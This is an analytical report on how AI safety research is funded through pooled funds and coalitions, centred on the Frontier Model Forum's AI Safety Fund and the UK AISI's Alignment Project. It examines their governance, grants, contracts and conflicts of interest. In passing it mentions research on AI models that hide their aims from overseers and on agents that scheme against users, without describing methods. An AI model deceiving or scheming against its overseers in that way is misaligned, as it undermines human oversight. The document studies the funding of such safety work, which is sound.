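# Pooled funds and multi-funder coalitions for AI safety research

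## What a pooled fund for AI safety research is

A pooled fund holds money from several funders in one account and spends it through a single decision-making process. Funders that jointly support a programme form a coalition, whether or not they pool their money. In AI safety research, these funders can include philanthropies, governments and AI companies, and they have jointly funded a handful of programmes since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has led the Alignment Project since 2025. In 2026, five funders issued a joint call for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

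AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities and developing ways to monitor or contain those models. It also includes alignment research, which the Alignment Project defines roughly as trying to make AI systems act on the goals people actually have, without unintended or harmful behaviour.

### Who pays for the research

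Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them), do much of this work themselves but publish little about its cost. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). The 6% applies only to research and development, not to all of that spending. If research took even a quarter of the total, safety's share would be about $150 million for the three months, before salaries.

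Most funding for AI safety research outside AI companies comes from philanthropy, mainly from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

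Manifund, a charitable grants platform, maintains the broadest list of the other funders, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The share falls mainly because Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. These numbers are rough because some money appears in two rows, several entries are guesses, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November 2026.

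Counting organisations also makes the field look more diverse than it is. Moskovitz personally supplies $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grant process, recommended in its main 2026 round. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) remarks that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time. Much of the money may also rise and fall together. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that older donors such as Moskovitz and the investor Jaan Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI companies too,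 so a crash in those companies' value could hit several nominally independent funders at once.

Government spending is harder to total because Manifund's table covers grantmakers, not public budgets, but individual programmes give some idea of the scale. AI Forge, which two US research agencies run jointly, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year. The Alignment Project, whose backers include AISI and public bodies from Canada and Australia, has a little over £27 million. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the government institutes that test models in the US, the UK and the EU as small teams that depend on outside expertise to carry out their basic mandates.

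The programmes that mix companies, governments and philanthropies are small compared with these sums. The Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund (a little over $10 million) and the multi-agent call (up to $10 million) total about $55 million over several years. Pools among private donors are larger. Manifund expects three of them, the Astralis Foundation, Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, to distribute about $185 million in 2026, a tenth of the total in its table.

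### Five ways to share a programme

Funders can share a great deal or very little. Suppose, for example, that a government agency puts up £5 million, a foundation £3 million and a frontier developer £2 million for research on AI models that hide their aims from the people overseeing them. One applicant asks for £400,000 to test whether the developer's newest model does this. The foundation is enthusiastic, the agency finds the proposal sound but unexciting, and the developer would rather the money went elsewhere.

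| Form | Who sets topic and criteria | Who picks the projects | Who signs contracts and decides on renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pot, one board | The board | The board | The board, through its staff |
| One pot with earmarks | The board, within each funder's conditions | The board, with £2 million reserved for the developer's topic | The board |
| Lead agency | The agency, after consulting its partners | The agency | The agency |
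| Joint call | All three together | Each funder, for its own share | Each funder |
| Matched grants | The agency sets the terms of the match | The foundation and the developer | Each funder |

When funders share one pot and one board, each of them pays part of every grant. If the board approves the test, £200,000 comes from the agency, £120,000 from the foundation and £80,000 from the developer, even though the developer argued against the study. The proposal passes under a simple majority rule, with the agency's lukewarm support, but fails if the vote must be unanimous.

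Earmarking means that a funder requires its share to go to a named topic, country or type of recipient. Say the developer reserves its £2 million for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. That condition changes the fund's spending only if the board would otherwise have spent less than £2 million on interpretability. If the board already planned to spend £3 million, it can count the developer's money towards that total and leave every grant as it was. Economists call this fungibility, meaning that money given for one purpose can free other money for another.

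Under a lead agency, the partners send or promise their money and the agency runs the programme by its own rules. The agency decides where to rank the test of the developer's model, probably in the middle of its list. The foundation and the developer may advise or see a shortlist, but they have most of their power before they sign and when the agency asks them for a second contribution. The Alignment Project is closest to this form. Manifund calls it a pooled fund and the project's own site calls it a global fund, so readers can't tell from the word "fund" who makes the decisions.

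A joint call is a shared invitation for proposals in which each funder keeps its own money and may choose its own projects. Applicants see one text and one deadline. The foundation can pay for the test out of its own £3 million, and neither of the other funders can stop it. However, the three lose control over the overall mix of projects. They may all want the same project, or all pass over a topic because each assumes another will fund it.

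Matched grants involve the least sharing between funders. The agency offers a pound for every pound that others give to research on the agreed topic, so if the foundation gives the applicant £200,000, the agency adds £200,000. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered one-to-one matches. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also describes an implicit match. Many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any single source, so a dollar from another funder lets them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Tallinn set a different kind of condition, offering to contribute $10 million to Lightcone Commons if other funders brought another $10 million.

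The scale measures how much money and procedure the funders share, which is a poor guide to how much control each of them keeps. In the matching example, the agency shares almost nothing with its partners but lets them choose the projects for its entire £5 million.

Ordinary co-funding involves too little coordination to count as pooling. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had raised that sum during 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund. Those funders supported the same organisation but did not run anything together.

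### Roles and decisions

Descriptions of joint programmes often fail to distinguish the roles of the people involved. Funders supply the money, and an administrator runs the call for proposals, the review, the contracts and the payments on their behalf. An administrator that stands between the funders and the researchers and has no stake in the results is a neutral intermediary. In the invented programme, a research charity could fill that role, but the developer could not. An advisory board suggests directions, a review panel scores the proposals, and the grantee does the research.

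It is easy to mistake a fund's advisers for its decision-makers. In 2026 the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process asked nine outside groups for opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. Manifund reports that the organisation later had to correct earlier messages in which it had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

Six decisions matter most, and funders can share some of them while keeping others. They choose the topic, which also determines what will not be studied. They write the criteria, where a phrase such as "practical relevance" can favour work that developers find useful. They select projects. They agree contract terms, including who owns the results and what access the researcher gets to a company's models. They decide whether the grantee may publish freely or must show drafts to a sponsor first. Finally, they decide whether to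 renew the grant, which gives a funder influence even if it took no part in the other decisions, because a researcher who hopes for a second grant has a reason not to displease the funder.

### Reasons to pool and reasons for worry

Scale is the most obvious reason to pool, although it matters less to the largest funder than to everyone else. Coefficient alone gave Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, $160 million, several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. A donor with £2 million can back a large programme only by joining other funders.

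Such a donor also lacks staff who can judge the proposals. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. A pool gives small funders access to this scarce expertise, but it also means that fewer separate judgements get made.

Researchers benefit from writing one application instead of several. When the funding site grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33, at about $30,000 each, so 548 teams wrote proposals that went unfunded. A joint call saves applicants as much paperwork as a full pool does, but making grantees independent of a sponsor requires the sponsor to give up control over selection, contracts and renewal. A researcher who studies the flaws in a developer's model has good reason to want funding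 that the developer cannot withdraw, and that independence gives readers more reason to trust the findings.

Coefficient Giving usually advises other donors on their separate giving instead of building central pools. One reason is that a policy group's funders affect its standing, so a European group does better with identifiably European donors. That argument has little force for laboratory research, where Coefficient's point about blind spots is stronger. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety research, and says it is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. If that fund's donors had given their money to Coefficient instead, the same delay could have held up all of it. But the fund is itself a pool of several donors, so the lesson seems to be to keep several independent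 decision-makers, which can include pools.

Pooling can dilute funders' choices, because joint decisions tend to favour projects no funder objects to over projects one funder values highly (lowest-common-denominator drift). Proposals like the test of the developer's model would suffer. Committees can also be slow. Coefficient, where a typical grant needs the active approval of one person besides its investigator, approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. A board whose members work for three employers would struggle to decide that quickly.

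Capture occurs when a sponsor steers the programme towards its own interests. The risk is higher when there are conflicts of interest, where someone with influence over a grant stands to gain or lose from who receives it or from the results of the research. Developers have the most obvious conflicts, but philanthropies can have them too. In October 2026 Coefficient said it would by default donate its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would have no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

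Money paid into a pool may only replace other spending on the same work. Additionality is the part of a contribution that raises total spending on the work above what it would otherwise have been. If the developer pays £2 million into the pool but cuts £1.5 million from its existing university grants, its contribution adds £500,000, though the public announcement would look the same as if it had cut nothing.

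### What evidence exists

Nobody appears to have published a study that directly compares pooled with single-funder programmes in AI safety. There are few programmes to compare, the oldest dates from 2023, and the value of this kind of research can take years to become clear. Most of the relevant evidence therefore concerns other fields. The funds' own documents contain their formal rules but seldom record how disagreements between funders ended. There are economic models of when a contribution increases total funding and of what happens when many funders steer one programme, but they rely on assumptions that real donors may not meet. Experiments on review panels test how groups score proposals, and statistical studies estimate how far one source of research money displaces another. Coalitions in global health and in industry-funded research have longer records, including failures. Other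 studies examine whether sponsors influence the findings they pay for.

Gaps in the data would make a direct comparison difficult even if someone attempted one. Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, uses AI to assign most of its subject labels and best guesses for the totals of funders that do not report. It itemises only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving. The backers of the Alignment Project have not published how much each contributed.

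## The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund on 25 October 2023. They also named the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded earlier that year. Four philanthropic partners joined them in the fund: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Schmidt co-founded, replaces him in later lists of funders. The eight funders committed "over $10 million", and the Forum has used the same imprecise figure since.

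According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the money would go mainly to new ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The four companies also tied the fund to voluntary commitments they had made at the White House that year, which included helping outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The fund therefore let the companies show that they were keeping a public promise.

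### Who paid

The announcements don't break down the total by funder, but tax records supply part of the breakdown. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, which draws on OpenAI's tax filings, lists $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit to Meridian Prime, the charity that administered the fund. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but OpenAI almost certainly reported it for 2024, because the grants Kindora lists under 2025 add up exactly to the $7,610,333 on OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024.

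A second listing, Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, shows a $1 million grant for the AI Safety Fund from a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It also shows $1 million in general support from Founders Pledge, but does not link that grant to the AI Safety Fund. If OpenAI and Schmidt gave nothing beyond these grants, the other six funders must have given more than $1.3 million each on average.

The fund was a minor part of OpenAI's giving. In the same year, OpenAI's nonprofit spent about $4.9 million on its own "superalignment" grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, nearly five times what it put into the fund. These grants also gave OpenAI a simpler way to shape outside research than the pooled fund did.

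### What Meridian did and what the companies did

The Forum could hardly have run the fund itself at the start. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced by the data site Siviq, shows that it hired its first employee besides the executive director in March 2024. The return also lists $2 million in membership dues, no contributions received and no grants paid, so the fund's money did not pass through the Forum's accounts in that period.

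The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health, administered the fund. It had no evident stake in AI, so it fits the definition of a neutral intermediary. Through an affiliated charity, Meridian Prime, it issued the calls for proposals, received the applications, arranged their evaluation and supplied the grant agreement. Meridian's fee does not appear in the fund's announcements or calls. Impala, a nonprofit data service, puts Meridian Prime's operating budget at about $1.9 million for 2024, but that covers all of the charity's work.

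The companies were involved from the beginning. Meridian Institute promised in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) to draw on the technical and operational expertise of the Forum's members. The founding announcement also provided for an advisory committee of independent experts, people with grantmaking experience and experts from AI companies. The committee would "support" Meridian, which suggests that Meridian made the final decisions on grants. But the announcements and calls do not name the committee's members, give the companies' share of the seats or set out any voting rules.

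The calls were published on Meridian Prime's letterhead without named authors, but they show some of the Forum's influence. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (request for proposals, 2024) on cybersecurity required projects to study frontier models, and it links to the Forum's website for a definition of that term. Projects also had to study versions that companies had already deployed, which ruled out work on models used only inside a company. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity was looser and also accepted research on specialised tools for biological design. Its suggested reading includes work by Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as by the research organisations RAND and Apollo Research. This is weak evidence of steering, since any 2024 reading list on AI and biological weapons would probably have included the developers' own tests.

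The calls linked to a conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement. Each call also stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out an award. This protects applicants who have criticised a funder such as OpenAI, but it does little for a sound project on a subject the funders would prefer not to have studied. The calls listed technical problems with models and did not invite research on whether developers follow their own safety procedures. Applicants could propose other topics, but only within the domain of each call.

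Evaluators scored proposals on eight criteria, with no published weights. The first, impact, included the "practical applicability" of the results. Other criteria covered feasibility, the team's record, equity and a plan for outside researchers to check the work. The fund preferred open-source release of results unless openness could cause harm. It also asked applicants whether it could share strong proposals with other philanthropists, which gave rejected projects another chance at funding and might have brought in money from outside the pool.

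### Two rounds in two years

The founding announcement promised a call for proposals within a few months, but the fund awarded its first grants without an open competition. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (Frontier Model Forum, April 2024), Meridian wrote that the initial grants would go to "solicited grantees" working on evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Meridian planned to name the grantees in July.

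*Latest from the FMF*, a June 2025 post by the Frontier Model Forum, describes two benchmarks that the fund supported and that were complete by early that year. Both probably came from this first round. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a set of 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, to test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and held back publication until a review had checked whether the prompts themselves were dangerous. The Forum gives no funding amount for either project or for the round as a whole.

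The open calls followed at the end of 2024, more than a year after the founding announcement. The third, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, covered ways to identify, monitor and test AI systems that act on their own, and ways to mark or trace AI-generated media.

| Call | Opened | Deadline | Size of grants | Days from opening to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $350,000 to $600,000, with 8 to 10 planned | 388 |
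| AI agents and synthetic media | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | Up to $500,000 | 360 |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, lists 11 organisations that received more than $5 million in total, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The average grant was about $455,000, and at most one in nine proposals succeeded. The projects include software from Apollo Research to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, a Morgan State University comparison of cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and automated red teaming for biosecurity by the British company Faculty. Judging by their titles, at most eight of the 11 projects concern biosecurity or cybersecurity, and none concerns synthetic media.

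Applicants waited more than ten months after the deadlines for a public result, nearly as long as the one-year limit on the projects. Some may have received their money sooner, since the announcement describes grants already received, and FAR.AI, one of the 11 recipients, listed the fund among its 2025 supporters. Still, the calls were for studies of the newest models, and a test plan from January 2025 would have needed revision by the end of the year.

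Part of the delay has an obvious cause. The fund lost its administrator in the middle of the round.

### The move to the Forum

The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it was closing (the Forum dates this to June). It blamed a decline in upcoming work and funding conditions for American nonprofits, laid off most of its staff and planned to close by the end of September. Its notice does not suggest a dispute with the companies. By 12 May, sixteen weeks after the first deadline, the fund had not announced any results.

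Management then passed to the Forum. A surviving copy of the AI Safety Fund home page attributes the choice to the Forum's close connection to frontier developers and its "ability to align research investments with emerging AI safety priorities". Continuity was presumably another reason, since more than 100 applicants were already waiting and a new outside administrator would have taken weeks or months to set up.

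The two administrators answer to different people. Meridian had its own board and clients in many fields. The Forum depends on its members' dues, and each voting member appoints one director. In mid-2024 the board had five voting directors, apparently one for each founding company plus the Forum's executive director. The tax return lists four of the five as independent, but on that form "independent" means only that a director takes no salary from the organisation and does no significant business with it, so an executive of OpenAI or Google can qualify.

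The philanthropic funders have no comparable route to the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires members to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, which a foundation cannot do. Tallinn and the foundations may have privately negotiated some say over the fund, but the Forum has not announced any such agreement.

The Forum has a conflict-of-interest policy. Directors sign a statement every year, and some must disclose financial interests and family ties. These disclosures could reveal that a director owns shares in a grantee. The policy does not address the more basic conflict, which is that grantees test the products of the companies that appoint the directors.

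The fund lost more independence over some decisions than others. Meridian's calls had already set the topics and criteria for the second round. It is unclear how independent the selection was, because the December announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but not who conducted it or whether Meridian finished it before closing. The Forum now handles any remaining matters with the grantees, as well as any renewals. Renewal is a real prospect, since SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, which built the two earlier benchmarks, are both among the 11 grantees of 2025. If SecureBio finds that a Forum member's newest model gives dangerous help, it has to report this to the Forum, whose board includes that member and from which SecureBio may want a third grant.

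There is no public sign that the Forum has interfered with a grantee, but it no longer publicizes some of the old protections. An earlier version of its *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as independently administered. The current page says the Forum manages the fund directly, and it uses the word "independent" only for the research. Neither the page nor the December announcement mentions an advisory committee, the conflict-of-interest policy for grants or the promise to critics. The Forum may well have kept all three, and it could easily confirm this publicly.

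### The case for being close to developers

The argument for the new arrangement is that developers know which questions matter. They see what a model can do before outsiders do, know which of their tests have become too easy, and can tell a researcher what result would make them delay a release. A fund with no connection to developers could easily pay for tests that none of them would use. SecureBio's virology test is a good example of research that meets developers' needs. Their safety teams, regulators and academics can all run it on a new model because SecureBio has given them access to the data.

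This is a good argument for consulting developers, but they can give advice without controlling the money. The fund's original design already gave company experts a place on the advisory committee. The transfer also put the Forum in charge of the contracts, and it is hard to see how that improves the choice of questions. It may make some practical matters easier, such as arranging access to a model, although the Forum has not promised grantees any special access.

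Another of the Forum's projects has a safeguard that the fund could copy. With Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, the Forum is paying for a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biological work. Two groups attempt the same multi-step procedure, one with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results to determine whether and when they are published. This is meant to keep dangerous details from spreading, but it also takes the decision away from companies that may be embarrassed by their models' results. It is unclear from the Forum's post whether any of the money comes from the AI Safety Fund.

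### What is left to spend

The second round used about half of the fund. The first round and Meridian's costs used an unknown amount more, so probably less than $5 million, and possibly much less, remained at the end of 2025. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security.

With so little money left, a narrow plan is sensible. Another open call would have a hundred teams write proposals for perhaps eight or ten grants, and the last call took a year. A few hundred thousand dollars can fund a missing benchmark or complete an unfinished trial. But someone has to decide what counts as a bottleneck, and a developer is likely to think first of whatever is holding up its own safety work. An open call lets outsiders propose problems that the companies have not noticed or do not want to raise. If the Forum goes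 back to inviting grantees, as Meridian did in 2024, it will choose both the question and the researcher.

So far there is little evidence by which to judge the plan. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds, and its latest news was the December 2025 announcement. The Forum's general list of updates, as of June 2026, had one entry for the year, a February report on how members share information about threats. The Forum had not announced any 2026 grants from the fund in either place.

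## The Alignment Project led by the UK AI Security Institute

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with nine partners and a little over £15 million. By February 2026, when AISI announced the first grantees, the project had 15 partners and £27 million. Frontier developers contribute to it, as they did to the AI Safety Fund, but a government institute runs it.

### Cash, cloud credits and venture capital

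The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the founding partners as two Canadian bodies (the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, which runs a research programme for the institute), two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The partners offered grants of up to £1 million per project, free cloud computing from Amazon, and venture capital for companies with commercial alignment products.

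Six more partners joined in February 2026: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is itself a pooled fund.

Only three contributions have a published figure. Amazon's appeared in the launch announcement, Canada's in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), and OpenAI's in its own *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

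| Contributor | Form | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Grants to Canadian researchers | Up to $1 million, presumably Canadian |
| OpenAI | Cash | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Private investors | Venture capital in return for shares | None |
| Other partners, including Anthropic and Microsoft | Not specified | None |

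Davidson describes Amazon's credits as an addition to the original £15 million, but AISI has not explained how it counts them. Depending on how it does, about £16 million to £21 million of the £27 million has no publicly identified funder. AISI presumably supplied much of this.

The new money arrived when AISI had more good proposals than it could pay for. After the applications came in, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, appealed for funders on Bluesky, writing that about 100 applications were very promising and that the project was £13 million to £17 million short. The February partners brought £12 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 funded projects, the average was £450,000, so the new money paid for about 27 projects and OpenAI's share for about 12. This is fairly good evidence that the contributions enlarged the programme, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would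 otherwise have spent its $7.5 million on other outside research, which matters for additionality.

### One application, stage by stage

In the summer of 2025, researchers at a British university who wanted funding from the Alignment Project had to submit an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the university, so a PhD student could usually join the team but not lead it.

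AISI's "research sponsors", experts who later advise the applicants, judged the expressions of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five. Actionability includes how well the research fits the needs of industry or regulators. This stage was scheduled to take one week, from the deadline on 10 September to the results on 17 September.

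If the test made the shortlist, AISI would assign the team a sponsor, who would spend about a month helping them improve it. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors could advise on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and made a final check before the team submitted the full application in mid-October.

The sponsor then had to step back while a separate panel assessed the full application and made a recommendation, and a selection board made the decision. AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid "advocacy bias" and barred them from telling applicants the outcome. If the board approved the test, the sponsor returned for progress calls, typically once a month.

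The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, about one in 13 of those submitted. It had planned to notify applicants by 19 November 2025 but did not announce the grants until February 2026. Even so, the round took 204 days from opening to announcement, a little over half as long as either of the AI Safety Fund's open calls.

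AISI's own researchers held most of the power to reject applications. About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, where the sponsors did the judging, and Irving wrote that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed all of them. The panel and the board rejected at most 41. The rule keeping a proposal's sponsor off the panel is sensible, since anyone who has spent a month improving a proposal will want it to win, but it applied only to the last 101 proposals.

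AISI's guidance also does not name the members of the two later bodies, the panel and the selection board. The award announcement mentions "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which may be the same two bodies under different names.

### One call, several budgets

AISI ran the call much as a lead agency would, with one portal, one timetable and one shortlist, but the funding arrangement is more like that of a joint call. AISI told applicants that each funder could review and score full applications by its own criteria, which there would be no reason to allow if one board controlled a single pot of money.

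The funders also used separate contracts. UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a standard, non-negotiable agreement for projects that AISI or its parent department funds, and says that other funders may issue different terms. AISI suggested four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the programme in general.

Companies could apply, but only certain funders would support them, and they might have to give up shares in return for investment. British subsidy law is one reason that not all funders would support companies, since those that had received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three years could be ineligible. The government's contract also requires the funded work to be non-commercial. These restrictions don't apply to venture investors, but they need a product that will sell.

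Canada's contribution shows most clearly how a partner could keep control of its money. CIFAR reserved its $1 million for Canadian research from the start. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the money went to four projects at Canadian universities, each of which received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Three of the four lead researchers already held AI chairs from CIFAR, which counts the grants as part of its own research programme. The first-year grants total $660,000, so the remaining $340,000 would not cover a second year for all four projects.

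The earmark changed little if AISI would have funded the same four projects anyway. Neither AISI nor CIFAR has published how the four ranked or whether CIFAR scored them separately.

AISI's guidance does not give any partner a veto over another's grants, so a developer in the coalition that disliked a research team's test could not veto another partner's grant for it. There is no public record of how often partners used their right to score separately.

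### Who sets the direction

The government has described the project's leadership in two ways. At the launch in July 2025, it said that AISI led the project and that an expert advisory board "guided" it. By February 2026, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the project as "led by" the same seven advisers. The Alignment Project site makes the weaker claim that the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus.

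The weaker wording is probably right, because AISI's guidance gives the advisers no part in selection and AISI staff wrote the research priorities. Hilton (2025) explains in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that the team deliberately focused on areas it thought other safety researchers underrated. Irving and Jacob Pfau, another AISI researcher, were among its co-authors.

The agenda also reflects AISI's own interests. Many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. One proposed method is debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner. Irving had worked on the theory of debate for years. AISI acknowledged the emphasis, planned to develop other areas to the same level of detail, and invited proposals outside the list.

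The coalition of 16 members started with an agenda from one research team. This gave the project a clearer direction than 16 organisations would probably have negotiated, but also exposed it to that team's blind spots. The open invitation reduced this problem somewhat, and the grants range from economics to the mathematics of how models learn. The advisers may have shaped the agenda in private, but the public documents do not record any decision they made or changed.

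### What the contract allows

The only contract AISI has linked for applicants is a template from its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which covers only the projects DSIT funds. Under its terms, researchers own what they produce, but the department gets a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use it "for the purpose of supporting other projects". The department may pass this licence on to others, and the permitted uses include selling products based on the work.

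The template does not define "other projects". If the hypothetical team wrote software to detect hidden aims, the department could apparently license it to another grantee or to a developer without paying the team. This is mostly an advantage for safety research, since a method helps only if people use it. It would be more of a concern for a university that hoped to sell the software.

No clause in the template requires researchers to get approval before publishing a paper. Grant money can pay for publication, and grantees must acknowledge the department's support and use its logo in publicity. The confidentiality clause is less clear. It defines confidential information to include anything the two sides develop during the project, but researchers must keep secret only what belongs to the department. Since researchers own their results, they should be free to publish them. Work they develop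 jointly with an AISI sponsor could be harder to classify.

Other funders may be stricter about publication. At a webinar for applicants in August 2025, AISI said that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that venture-backed work might involve commercially sensitive information. It advised applicants to check with their sponsor or funder before releasing results. The developers' terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company that paid for a study of AI models could ask to see the paper before publication.

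The department also has considerable power over running projects. It reviews each grant monthly and normally pays in arrears. It may change the scope or the amount with reasonable written notice, while the researchers may not change the funded activities. It can refuse to let them accept additional money from another funder. Either side can end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice, instead of the three months in the department's usual terms. The department can also suspend or reclaim money if an employee of the grantee brings it "into disrepute".

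Many of these terms look like ordinary protection for public money, and there is no public sign that DSIT has used them to punish an unwelcome finding. But a university cannot easily hire a researcher for two years on a grant that the funder can end in six weeks. A researcher whose results embarrassed the government would have to rely more on the department's restraint than on the contract for protection.

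### Conflicts of interest

AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Its guidance does not explain what reviewers had to declare or when they had to recuse themselves. DSIT's contract requires grantees to have procedures for their own conflicts of interest, but this requirement does not cover the people who select grantees.

The clearest case is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the advisory board. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is one of the 60 grantees and the first of three that AISI featured in its announcement. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and check claims without pursuing goals of its own. AISI has not published any recusal by Bengio, and its announcement does not include the size of the grant.

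Irving is also connected to LawZero. Its website has a profile page, *Geoffrey Irving*, that describes him as AISI's chief scientist but does not explain his role at LawZero, if he has one. The page is undated, so he may have had no link to LawZero when he and his team reviewed the applications. His connection deserves at least as much attention as Bengio's because Irving took part in the review, while the guidance does not show that Bengio did.

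LawZero might have won anyway, because its work fits AISI's agenda and few organisations attempt anything similar. A rule against funding any adviser's organisation would have forced AISI to choose between Bengio's advice and LawZero's research. AISI could have removed most of the doubt by publishing who assessed the proposal and confirming that Bengio and Irving took no part.

Other advisers have ties to developers or to possible applicants. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and has chaired its safety and security committee. The government's lists of advisers give only his university post. OpenAI was not a partner when the Alignment Project began, but seven months later it supplied about a fifth of the total. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Google is not a partner, but it has invested heavily in Anthropic, which is a partner.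 Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose list of research problems AISI recommended to applicants as a source of ideas.

These ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and a board without them would know less about how developers work. The ties would be more worrying if the advisers voted on grants. But their advice on research topics also affects which studies get money, so the government should have listed Kolter's OpenAI role beside his professorship.

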